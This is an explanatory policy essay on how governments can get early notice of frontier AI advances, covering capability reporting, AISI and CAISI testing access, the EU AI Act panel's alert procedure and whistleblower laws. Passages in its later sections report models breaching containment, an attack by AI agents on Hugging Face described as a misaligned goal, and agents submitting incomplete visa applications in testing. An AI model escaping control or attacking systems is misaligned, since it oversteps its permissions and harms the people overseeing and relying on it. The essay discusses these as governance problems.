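Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers report dangerous abilities while they are still incomplete. Apollo, which tests models for deception and related risks, defines a precursory capability as a smaller skill that a model needs to perform some more dangerous action. Developers would report these skills as soon as they identify them, before deployment.

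Testing each step of a task separately can reveal a model's progress earlier than testing the whole task. If a cyberattack requires five independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step half the time will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. If its success rate rises to 90% per step, it will complete the attack about 59% of the time. At the lower rate, a test of the whole attack would make the model look almost harmless, while tests of the separate steps would show how close it was to being able to carry out the attack.

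The reports would go to national AI safety institutes and similar bodies, such as the EU's AI Office. Apollo would sort precursory capabilities into zones by how close they are to an unacceptable risk. Recipients would handle reports more strictly when the capability was closer to that risk, and classify them if necessary. The institutes would also alert one another if the recipient could keep the information secure.

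This depends on someone knowing the steps in advance. A model might carry out an attack in a way that doesn't need the skills on the list. Many early steps, such as writing working code, are things every developer wants its models to do, so a list that began too early would lead developers to send the institutes many notices about ordinary progress.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Under differential disclosure, these recipients get different amounts of detail. For the quarter-compute training method, for example, officials could receive the size of the saving and the evidence for it, other developers could receive a warning that smaller models now need stricter tests, and the public could learn that the compute threshold was under review.

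### What governments have adopted

Governments have put parts of these proposals into practice, though not necessarily because of the papers. Companies agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, before any of the papers appeared, to let government institutes test models before deployment. The EU's compulsory notification covers some of what Belfield wants governments to know before training, as Executive Order 14110 did until it was revoked. But the laws in the EU and the three American states don't require developers to report a precursory capability when it first appears, and the United States still has no central federal office like the one O'Brien and colleagues recommend first.

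Governments have developed voluntary testing further than other forms of early notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the government's science and technology department, has agreements with major developers under which it receives models before release and tests their capabilities and safeguards. It also has a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

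The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also relies on voluntary agreements. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) dates CAISI's announcement of the three new agreements, which cover national security testing, to May 5, 2026. The White House finalised a wider voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not tell how early developers were supposed to hand over their models or what information had to come with them.

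A government that tests a model itself relies less on the developer's description of it, but it can test only what the developer submits. Agreements focused on model releases can easily miss a new training method or a model that a company keeps for its own research.

### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a set of US organisations. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim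 was to secure US systems before American partners received the models, and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

It is unclear how consistently the White House applied this policy. De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have finished with Astra by then, or the request may have come later. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners in the US and abroad access to Mythos 5.1, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

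On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. He did not name every model, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

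British testing of new models has continued, but it still depends on companies volunteering their models and on the US government tolerating the tests. Narayan said he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The UK government has since promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more testing, but it does not give AISI a right to access companies' models.

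British ministers also hear from developers directly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in a statement posted on December 1 that AI development might be nearing a point where it involves little or no human work. He based this on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, and he asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks. These calls gave the head of government early notice without anyone crossing a legal threshold, but a call doesn't give officials test results they can check.

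### Disclosing how AI builds AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose in writing how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force was working out how the government should deal with AI developers.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads that task force, which Trump established on October 4. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering mandatory reporting, but Clayton's main example was an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications during testing. He also wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies about their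 technical progress, which a duty to report incidents would not provide.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file confidential reports on automated research with the federal government every quarter and within four business days of a material change. The reports would describe how well humans were overseeing the research and include metrics that an auditor could check. They are meant to keep the government's standards from falling behind between reviews.

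Under these terms, the government could have learned of the quarter-compute method from the earlier example much sooner. If an AI system devised the method on March 1, 2027, and this counted as a material change in the company's automation, the company would have to report it by March 5, whereas the EU's Model Report would not be due until October. But if human researchers devised the method, the company's research would be no more automated than before, so it would have no material change to report.

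The usefulness of the filings would depend on the metrics chosen. A company could report the share of research tasks that AI agents finish without help. An auditor could check this figure against the company's logs, but the company could raise or lower it by changing what it counted as a task. Research acceleration is closer to what a government needs to know, but METR's wide range for Anthropic shows how hard it is to measure. Quarterly filings would at least reveal a gradual trend, even though the company might never consider any single week's change material.

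### Reasons to report late or vaguely

O'Brien and colleagues found that companies worry about leaks from governments, which could expose trade secrets or damage the companies' reputations. Testing can also carry legal risks, because someone who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets may have broken the law by receiving them. Reporting the result could then mean admitting to a crime.

A company may also fear how the government will respond to a frank report. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. Whatever prompted that decision, another company with a similar model could conclude that it might lose its foreign customers if it reported frankly.

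Companies can easily report an advance late because they seldom discover it all at once. Researchers see a surprising score during training, repeat the test, wait for the finished model and then consult lawyers. At each stage, the company can plausibly say that it doesn't yet know what the model can do. Companies can just as easily file a notice that is too vague for officials to act on. For example, a notice that a model has "improved at cybersecurity tasks" would be accurate for almost any new model.

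Deadlines and standard forms would help with both problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend reporting deadlines, and cite rules for cyber incidents that allow 72 hours in one case and one hour in another. For a capability advance, the deadline could run from the first test result above an agreed score, even if the company had not finished its analysis. A standard form could have fields for the score, the test and the amount of elicitation, which would leave less room for general statements.

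To address companies' fear of punishment, O'Brien and colleagues want safeguards against regulatory liability and the loss of trade secrets, modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but not everything a company does afterwards, or a company could report a dangerous model, release it anyway and claim immunity. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies might speak more freely to a body inside NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, because NIST isn't a regulator. But such a body could not order a company to explain a vague report.

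These remedies reduce the drawbacks of reporting but give a company little reason to do it. Practical help might give it one. Belfield suggests that government cybersecurity staff could help protect a training run they knew about, and that testers with advance notice could finish sooner, which matters to a company eager to release its model. Government contracts are a stronger incentive. CNA reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May that large developers should have to pass a security review of their upcoming models to be eligible for government contracts. A company would then have a reason to make its models look less capable than they are, so the reviewers would need to run their own tests.

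### When a notice could spread the method

Early reporting could also speed up the spread of the advance it describes. O'Brien and colleagues explain that defenders have more time when potential attackers don't know a capability exists or can't get a model that has it. If a report of a capability leaks, attackers learn that it exists. A leaked training method is worse, because a competitor or a hostile state could use it to build a model of its own. Even learning only that a fourfold saving is possible would give them reason to fund a search for the method.

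The simplest precaution against leaks is to tell fewer people. If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the information in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% with ten people and 18% with 200. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose that the coordinator collect only the information it needs to send a report to the right working group.

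However, every exclusion can remove someone who might have found a mistake. While the White House's request on AISI applied, any companies that followed it withheld their newest models from what Business Standard describes as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

Releasing the details in stages would let more people help. In a first notice, the company could state only that a training method reduces compute by a factor of four and that it has tested the method in runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP. If that seemed important, a few officials with security clearance could see the test results. They would examine the method itself only if the results left serious doubts, and they could do so at the company's offices without taking a copy. Apollo Research recommends a similar system for capabilities, with tighter controls as the danger increases.

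A government that only wants to know whether its compute threshold is out of date might not need to go beyond the first stage. If it doubts the company's figure, it will have to compare training runs with and without the method, and the details of those runs could reveal how the method works.

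## Expert panels that can raise an alert

A government receives early notice from a developer only if the developer decides to send it. An expert panel can raise an alert without waiting for the developer, as long as its members notice something worth raising. The European Union has gone furthest in giving experts this role. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a particular model, and the AI Office must then decide how to respond.

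The panel has 60 members, the most the rules allow. The European Commission appointed them on June 1, 2026, for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most members work in academia, and the rest work in public bodies, independent research or civil society.

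Nationality partly determined who was appointed. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and every EU country with a suitable applicant should have between one and three members. Going by the listed nationalities, 49 of the 60 members count toward the four-fifths, one more than the minimum, and all 27 EU countries have a member. Before the appointments, Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, objected to these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), saying that member states had pressed the Commission into them. Zenner doubted that the smallest countries could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies that develop them.

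The appointments partly meet this objection. The European Commission credits the members with experience in frontier AI and technical auditing, and they include Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the proposal for differential disclosure. But the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have proven expertise in only one of eight areas. These included the measurement of training compute and emergent risks, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If the Commission had spread the seats evenly, seven or eight members would specialise in each area. Those who best understood a new training method would then have to persuade more than 20 colleagues from other fields before the panel could send an alert about a model that used it.

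### Grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level (roughly, a risk to the EU as a whole) or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

The risk ground suits an alert about a model's new ability. For example, members might see published tests in which a model breaks into the control software of power stations, and find that operators across Europe use the same software. The risk must be "concrete", so this ground is hard to use for a general worry that models are improving too fast.

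The Article 51 ground is more useful when a compute threshold is out of date. A model can meet Article 51 by having high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute, or because the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's criteria for that decision include the size of the model and its dataset and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Panel members can therefore argue that a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in the regulated class. If the Commission agrees, it can designate the model, and the developer takes on the extra duties that come with systemic risk.

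An alert must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Members can add anything they consider relevant, including information they have gathered themselves. They don't need to prove the risk or to have seen the company's own data. An alert could be based entirely on published benchmark scores and a careful argument about what they mean.

### From a suspicion to a decision

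The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. To send it, they need a simple majority of all the panel's members, not only of those who vote. That means 31 votes out of 60, so if 40 members take part, more than three-quarters of them must be in favour. The panel's rules of procedure can make this easier by providing for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline.

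The panel submits the alert through a secure interface provided by the AI Office, and can correct or withdraw it there. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

There is a separate procedure for getting evidence that isn't public. Only a rapporteur, the member whom officials have appointed to lead a particular task, can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and at least a third of the members (20 of the 60) must authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task would fail without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking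 trade secrets into account. It also has two weeks to decide, and must give reasons if it refuses.

Suppose a later and much larger saving in compute lets a company train, with only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a model that seems to match the most advanced models. The company releases it on June 1, 2027, and doesn't notify the Commission because the model is below 10²⁵ FLOP. Some panel members see its scores that day. If they rely on public evidence, finish a draft in two weeks and take a week to vote, the AI Office receives the alert on June 21 and must decide by July 5, 34 days after the release.

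But the company might have trained the model specifically to do well on those benchmarks. The panel members may want to see the company's internal tests before making an accusation, in which case the alert takes much longer.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| June 14 | The rapporteur, with 20 members' authorisation, asks for the company's test results | Assumption |
| June 28 | The AI Office approves the request | Two-week limit |
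| July 19 | The company answers the Commission | Assumption |
| August 2 | At least 31 members vote for the alert, and the AI Office receives it | Assumption |
| August 12 | The AI Office asks the panel for more information | Allowed at any time before the decision |
| September 2 | The panel answers, which makes the alert complete | Assumption |
| September 16 | The AI Office decides | Two-week limit, counted from September 2 |

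The decision comes 107 days after the release. Without the question on August 12, the AI Office would have had to decide by August 16. The panel took three weeks to answer, but the question delayed the decision by a month. The alert counts as complete only when the panel has answered, so the AI Office gets a full two weeks from that date, even though it had already used ten days of its original two weeks. The European Commission's regulation doesn't limit how many times the AI Office can restart the period by asking a question.

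Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. On the slow schedule, the AI Office would decide whether to investigate the model about two weeks before a freely downloadable equivalent might appear, compared with nearly three months on the fast one. The members would have to choose between a well-supported alert and one early enough to be useful, unless they sent a short alert first and revised it when the company answered.

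### The AI Office on both sides

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. Its staff manage conflicts of interest, check that members follow the rules of procedure, and process national authorities' requests for the panel's help. They also propose those rules, which the panel can adopt only with the secretariat's agreement.

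This arrangement has practical advantages because the AI Office already holds confidential documents from developers and has to keep them secure, and its staff know what evidence an investigation would need. A separate secretariat would have to develop the same security and expertise to support 60 part-time experts.

It also gives the AI Office a great deal of influence over the panel that is supposed to alert it. The AI Office helps to run the panel, rules on its requests for information and decides what happens to its alerts. It could close an alert within two weeks. The European Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for an alert they prepare on their own initiative, which could take weeks of work.

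The AI Office can't stop the panel from voting for an alert, and this is the members' main protection. They have less protection after the vote, because the regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert or to report the closure to the AI Board. It does require the Office to report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for information and the Office's decisions on them, and to explain any refusal to the panel. Extending these duties to closed alerts would take little work and would not expose any company's secrets, since the Board could receive the reasons in confidence.

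### Suspicion before evidence

According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, the information route is meant to equip the panel for its tasks, which include raising alerts. But members must already suspect something before they can use it, because they have to name a task and explain why they can't complete it without particular documents. So a rapporteur can't ask every large developer whether it has recently discovered anything surprising.

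That matters most for models in internal use. Panel members cannot see benchmark scores for a model that nobody outside the company has used, so they have no reason to ask for its test results. Kwon and Casper pointed out that regulators in general face this problem. The panel faces it twice, because its members must first suspect something and then convince officials who may have no more information than they do.

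Panel members can't be employees of an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their impartiality. This keeps companies from influencing alerts, but it also excludes the people most likely to hear of an advance first. A member whose organisation tests unreleased models might know about one, but a confidentiality agreement with the developer would probably prevent them from telling the panel.

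Even when a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors assigned to the task, normally two, can see the company's documents, and only for a limited time. At least 28 of the 31 members who must vote for an alert will have to trust those three without having read the evidence.

If at least three members want a public hearing instead, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. Outsiders such as academics or former employees could give evidence, which could help establish whether training costs were falling across the industry. But the Commission must publish the conclusions and who took part, so few people would use a hearing to reveal one company's secret method.

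### A method without a model

The other limit is that both grounds for an alert in Article 90 concern a model. In the earlier example, the company confirms on March 1, 2027 that its method needs a quarter of the compute. Even if a panel member heard about it that day, the panel could not send a valid alert, because there would be no model that posed a risk or met the conditions in Article 51.

The method could be the subject of an alert only once the company used it. The small model that the company trains in the summer is well behind its best one, so it probably fits neither ground. The flagship fits the Article 51 ground, but the company has to notify the Commission of it by June 15 anyway, so an alert would add nothing to what the AI Office knows about the model's status. The alert procedure is therefore useless for this method until someone uses the method to build a highly capable model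 below the threshold. A speedup in research would be just as hard to report, because it involves a company's work as a whole, not any one model.

An alert might not be able to cover a model still inside a company. Some legal experts argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official has said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but will if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that interpretation, the act wouldn't cover a dangerous model in testing until it escaped, which is too late for an early warning.

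The panel's tasks also include advising the AI Office on which models to classify as having systemic risk, and members could use that advice to report a method. They could explain that a given amount of compute now yields four times as much performance, and the Commission can change the threshold on that basis. The advice doesn't have to concern a specific model, but the AI Office has no two-week deadline for answering it.

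### Why the hurdles exist

The Commission chose to require a majority of members for an alert because an alert can have serious consequences for a developer, as the recitals of its regulation explain. Letting any member send one might bring earlier warnings, but it would also make false alarms more likely. If each of 60 members independently had a 1% chance of sending an unfounded alert in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 45%. Each unfounded alert would take up some of the AI Office's time and could lead to an investigation of a company that had done nothing wrong. After several, officials would presumably take the next alert less seriously.

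A majority vote also gives an alert more weight. When 31 experts from many countries and disciplines agree, it will be hard for a company to dismiss the concern as one researcher's obsession, or for the AI Office to close the alert without good reasons.

The limits on information are even easier to defend. If each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, the annual chance of a leak is about 0.3% with three readers and 6% with 60. That difference justifies some inconvenience when the information is a training method that a rival could copy. Developers would also resist requests much more strongly if they expected all 60 members to read the answers.

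The hurdles do the most harm when a concern is new, because it usually has few supporters. A cheaper training method might worry the compute specialists months before it worried anyone else on the panel. One remedy would be to lower the requirement for alerts. A milder one would be to let perhaps five members send the AI Office a confidential note on any technical change, whether or not it involves a particular model, and to require a written reply within two weeks. A note would not start an investigation, so a false one would do little damage. Under the regulation, members are already free to write such notes, but the AI Office is not obliged to answer them.

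### The panel's first months

Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's full powers to enforce them came only a year later. In July 2025, the news service MLex reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during that year (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten months.

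The Commission has announced no qualified alert since, and its accounts of the panel's work up to November 25, 2026, don't mention one. This is fairly good evidence that the panel hasn't sent one, because the first use of the power would be news, but it isn't conclusive. The documents that the regulation requires the secretariat to publish include opinions, recommendations and the conclusions of hearings, but not alerts, so the panel could have sent one in confidence.

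The panel's role so far has been to advise. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, convened a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement and how well people can still monitor what models do. The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and the panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, explain whether it affected the EU, and describe what they had changed in response. By October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

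This was probably much faster than the formal alert procedure would have been, because the Commission already wanted to act and no member had to gather 31 votes. It was also a response to incidents that were already public, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode shows that officials will use the panel's expertise once they know about a problem, but not whether the panel can alert them to one they haven't noticed.

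Members may get a chance to try, because the AI Office invited them at their November 23 meeting to propose topics for future work. The initial areas are evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and its social effects, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Training efficiency is not a separate area, although the Commission recruited experts in measuring compute. The AI Board is interested in related questions. At its November 18 meeting, it reviewed the latest capabilities and the automation of AI research, and heard from the panel's chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

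### Panels that assess evidence without alert powers

The UN General Assembly also established a scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region. Their mandate is to advance the scientific understanding of AI and inform UN deliberations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The panel publishes assessments for governments in general, but no regulator has to decide within two weeks how to respond to them.

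On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about the attack on Hugging Face. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

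The brief came out weeks after the attack, so it was not an early report, but it helps a regulator by separating what the incident established from what might follow. The panel concluded that the challenge for governments was moving from AI models to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined. The brief thus points to a weakness in rules about models, because a danger that comes from many agents working together is hard to describe in an alert that must concern a model. Members could still argue that the underlying model posed the risk.

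The UN panel also accepts people whom the EU's would exclude, such as Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind. When presenting the brief, she and others warned against apocalyptic language, and Bengio said experts still disagree about what they can "plausibly" extrapolate from the evidence. Company employees bring knowledge that academics lack, and their conflict of interest matters less on a panel that only assesses evidence than on one whose vote can lead to an investigation of a competitor. But an employee can't reveal an employer's secret training method to the 39 other members, so the panel is unlikely to learn of one this way.

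UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged more experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. He also noted a call for states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. Such a body could respond to warnings in a way the UN panel can't, but it doesn't exist yet.

The International AI Safety Report is another assessment of this kind. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because a yearly report was too slow for the field, the writers published shorter updates in October and November 2025, which cut the wait for new findings from more than a year to about nine months. That is soon enough to correct an official's general picture of what AI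 can do, but too slow for an advance that goes from internal use to public release in six weeks. The writers also work mainly from published research, so they usually learn of an advance after its developer has disclosed it.

Bengio also belongs to the EU's panel, so he could quickly pass a published finding from one body to another. He could not share the confidential answers a company gives the Commission, because every member of the EU panel has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

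## Reports from employees and evidence gathered from outside

An engineer at an AI company may learn of a capability advance months before any expert panel does, but reporting it can be costly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

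California and the EU have since opened channels for AI employees, and Congress is considering protections for them. The quarter-compute method from the earlier example is a hard case for all of these measures, because an engineer who reported it would not be describing a violation of the law or any harm.

### California's covered employees

SB 53 added a whistleblower section to California's labour code, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces. The section protects "covered employees" who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report probably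 contributed to it. The developer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that a court could read this definition as covering only part of the safety team or as including anyone who works on information security. An engineer who makes training more efficient could easily fall outside either reading. Other employees still have the state's general protection, which covers only reports of lawbreaking.

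Contractors have even less protection. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal from the whistleblower provisions among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Developers often hire contractors to run safety evaluations, according to LawAI. Some of the first people to see a surprising test result therefore have no protection under SB 53 if they report it.

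California law would not protect a report of the quarter-compute method, even from a covered employee. Training models with less compute might eventually contribute to a disaster above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the engineer could hardly call that danger specific, as the law requires. The company's confidentiality agreement would probably still apply, since SB 53 overrides such agreements only for the disclosures it protects.

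The one exception depends on what the company has published. LawAI explains that any employee can safely report a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. If the company has promised in its framework to run new tests whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) increases fourfold, the method would require those tests, and an engineer could report the company for skipping them. If the framework counts only the raw number of operations, the engineer would have nothing to report.

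The law is better suited to reports about new abilities. A covered employee who reasonably believes that a model could shut down hospitals on its own and kill more than 50 people can report it before anyone is hurt. But LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. It also worries that employees will stay silent because they can't estimate whether a new risk would reach the threshold. New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it covers contractors and dangers to even one person.

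Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the employee every month and inform its directors every quarter, which might persuade managers to notify a government. Covered employees can use this process if they act in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI concludes that someone who makes a sincere but poorly supported report may therefore have no claim under the section if the company discovers who they are.

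An employee who meets all these conditions may still see little happen. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a report describes no violation, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000.

### The EU's anonymous inbox

In late November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened its own channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report harmful practices or violations of the AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible, so the tool is open to many people whom California leaves out.

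Its most useful feature is an inbox that lets officials put questions to an anonymous source. The source might at first report only that a company has cut its training costs. Officials could then ask how large the models in the tests were, who else had repeated the result and whether a document recorded it. The answers could give the AI Office enough detail to raise the claim with the company.

The European Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act before the EU's Whistleblower Directive protected people who report suspected breaches of the act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the date that protection begins. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that anyone who used the tool before then risked retaliation from an employer.

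The quarter-compute method isn't a breach, so the engineer could send a message about it but probably couldn't count on the directive for protection. The engineer would have to rely on anonymity, which is weak protection when few people know the secret. If only five researchers have seen the full results, the company has five suspects as soon as an official asks about the results. The AI Office could wait until more people knew, or include the question in a routine request to several companies, but both would take time.

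Outside researchers have a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. It requires a name, contact details and a description of the alleged infringement, so it doesn't suit someone who has found public evidence of a lawful advance.

### The bill before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than either, but it is not law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

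Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That route has also been slow. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate had not started debating the defence bill, after a vote to begin failed in July. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they take control of Congress next year, possibly with help from some Republicans, but that it will be difficult.

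According to Legal 500, the act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The act would protect many reports of dangerous new abilities that fall below California's threshold.

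Whether it would protect a report of the quarter-compute method depends on what else the engineer knows. An engineer who knows only that training now takes less compute can't point to a specific danger. One who also knows that the company is about to use the method to build a model that helps with cyberattacks, and to let anyone download it, has a much stronger case. But by then the company is already planning a particular model, and the government has lost the months in which it could have reconsidered its thresholds.

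Legislators could close this gap by protecting confidential reports of any technical change that makes a legal threshold unreliable, even if the employee cannot show that the change is dangerous. Companies would object, with some reason, that a disgruntled researcher could then give away valuable secrets. To reduce that risk, legislators could protect only reports that go to one secure government office and contain only what the first-stage notice described earlier contains, which is the size of the saving but not the method.

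### Interviews with laboratory staff

Whistleblower laws depend on an employee deciding to come forward. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments regularly interview laboratory staff instead of waiting for reports. An interviewer can ask everyone the same open question, such as what has surprised them most in the past three months. Employees can answer without first deciding whether the information is important enough to report or whether a statute covers it.

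Regular interviews also make it harder to identify a source. If officials speak to 50 researchers and then ask the company about its training efficiency, the company can't easily tell which of them mentioned it. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers know about the method. If officials choose the 50 at random, there is about a 65% chance that at least one knows. If only half of those who know would admit it, the chance that officials hear about the method falls to about 40%. Choosing people from the teams most likely to know would help, but it would also make each source easier to identify.

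Barnett considers using interviews to check that researchers are obeying an international ban on certain AI research. He notes that relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But interviews would fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate. Interviews would also become less useful as AI systems took over the research, since fewer people would know what had been discovered.

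Access to staff is the main practical obstacle. Outside evaluators such as METR have interviewed developers' employees with the company's cooperation. A government channel that doesn't depend on the developer's consent would need either a legal power to require interviews or employees willing to meet officials on their own time. Those volunteers would also need legal protection when they discussed lawful activity, or they would be in the same position as the engineer with the training method. Even if the law required interviews, a company could prepare its staff and send a lawyer to every meeting.

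### What outsiders can infer
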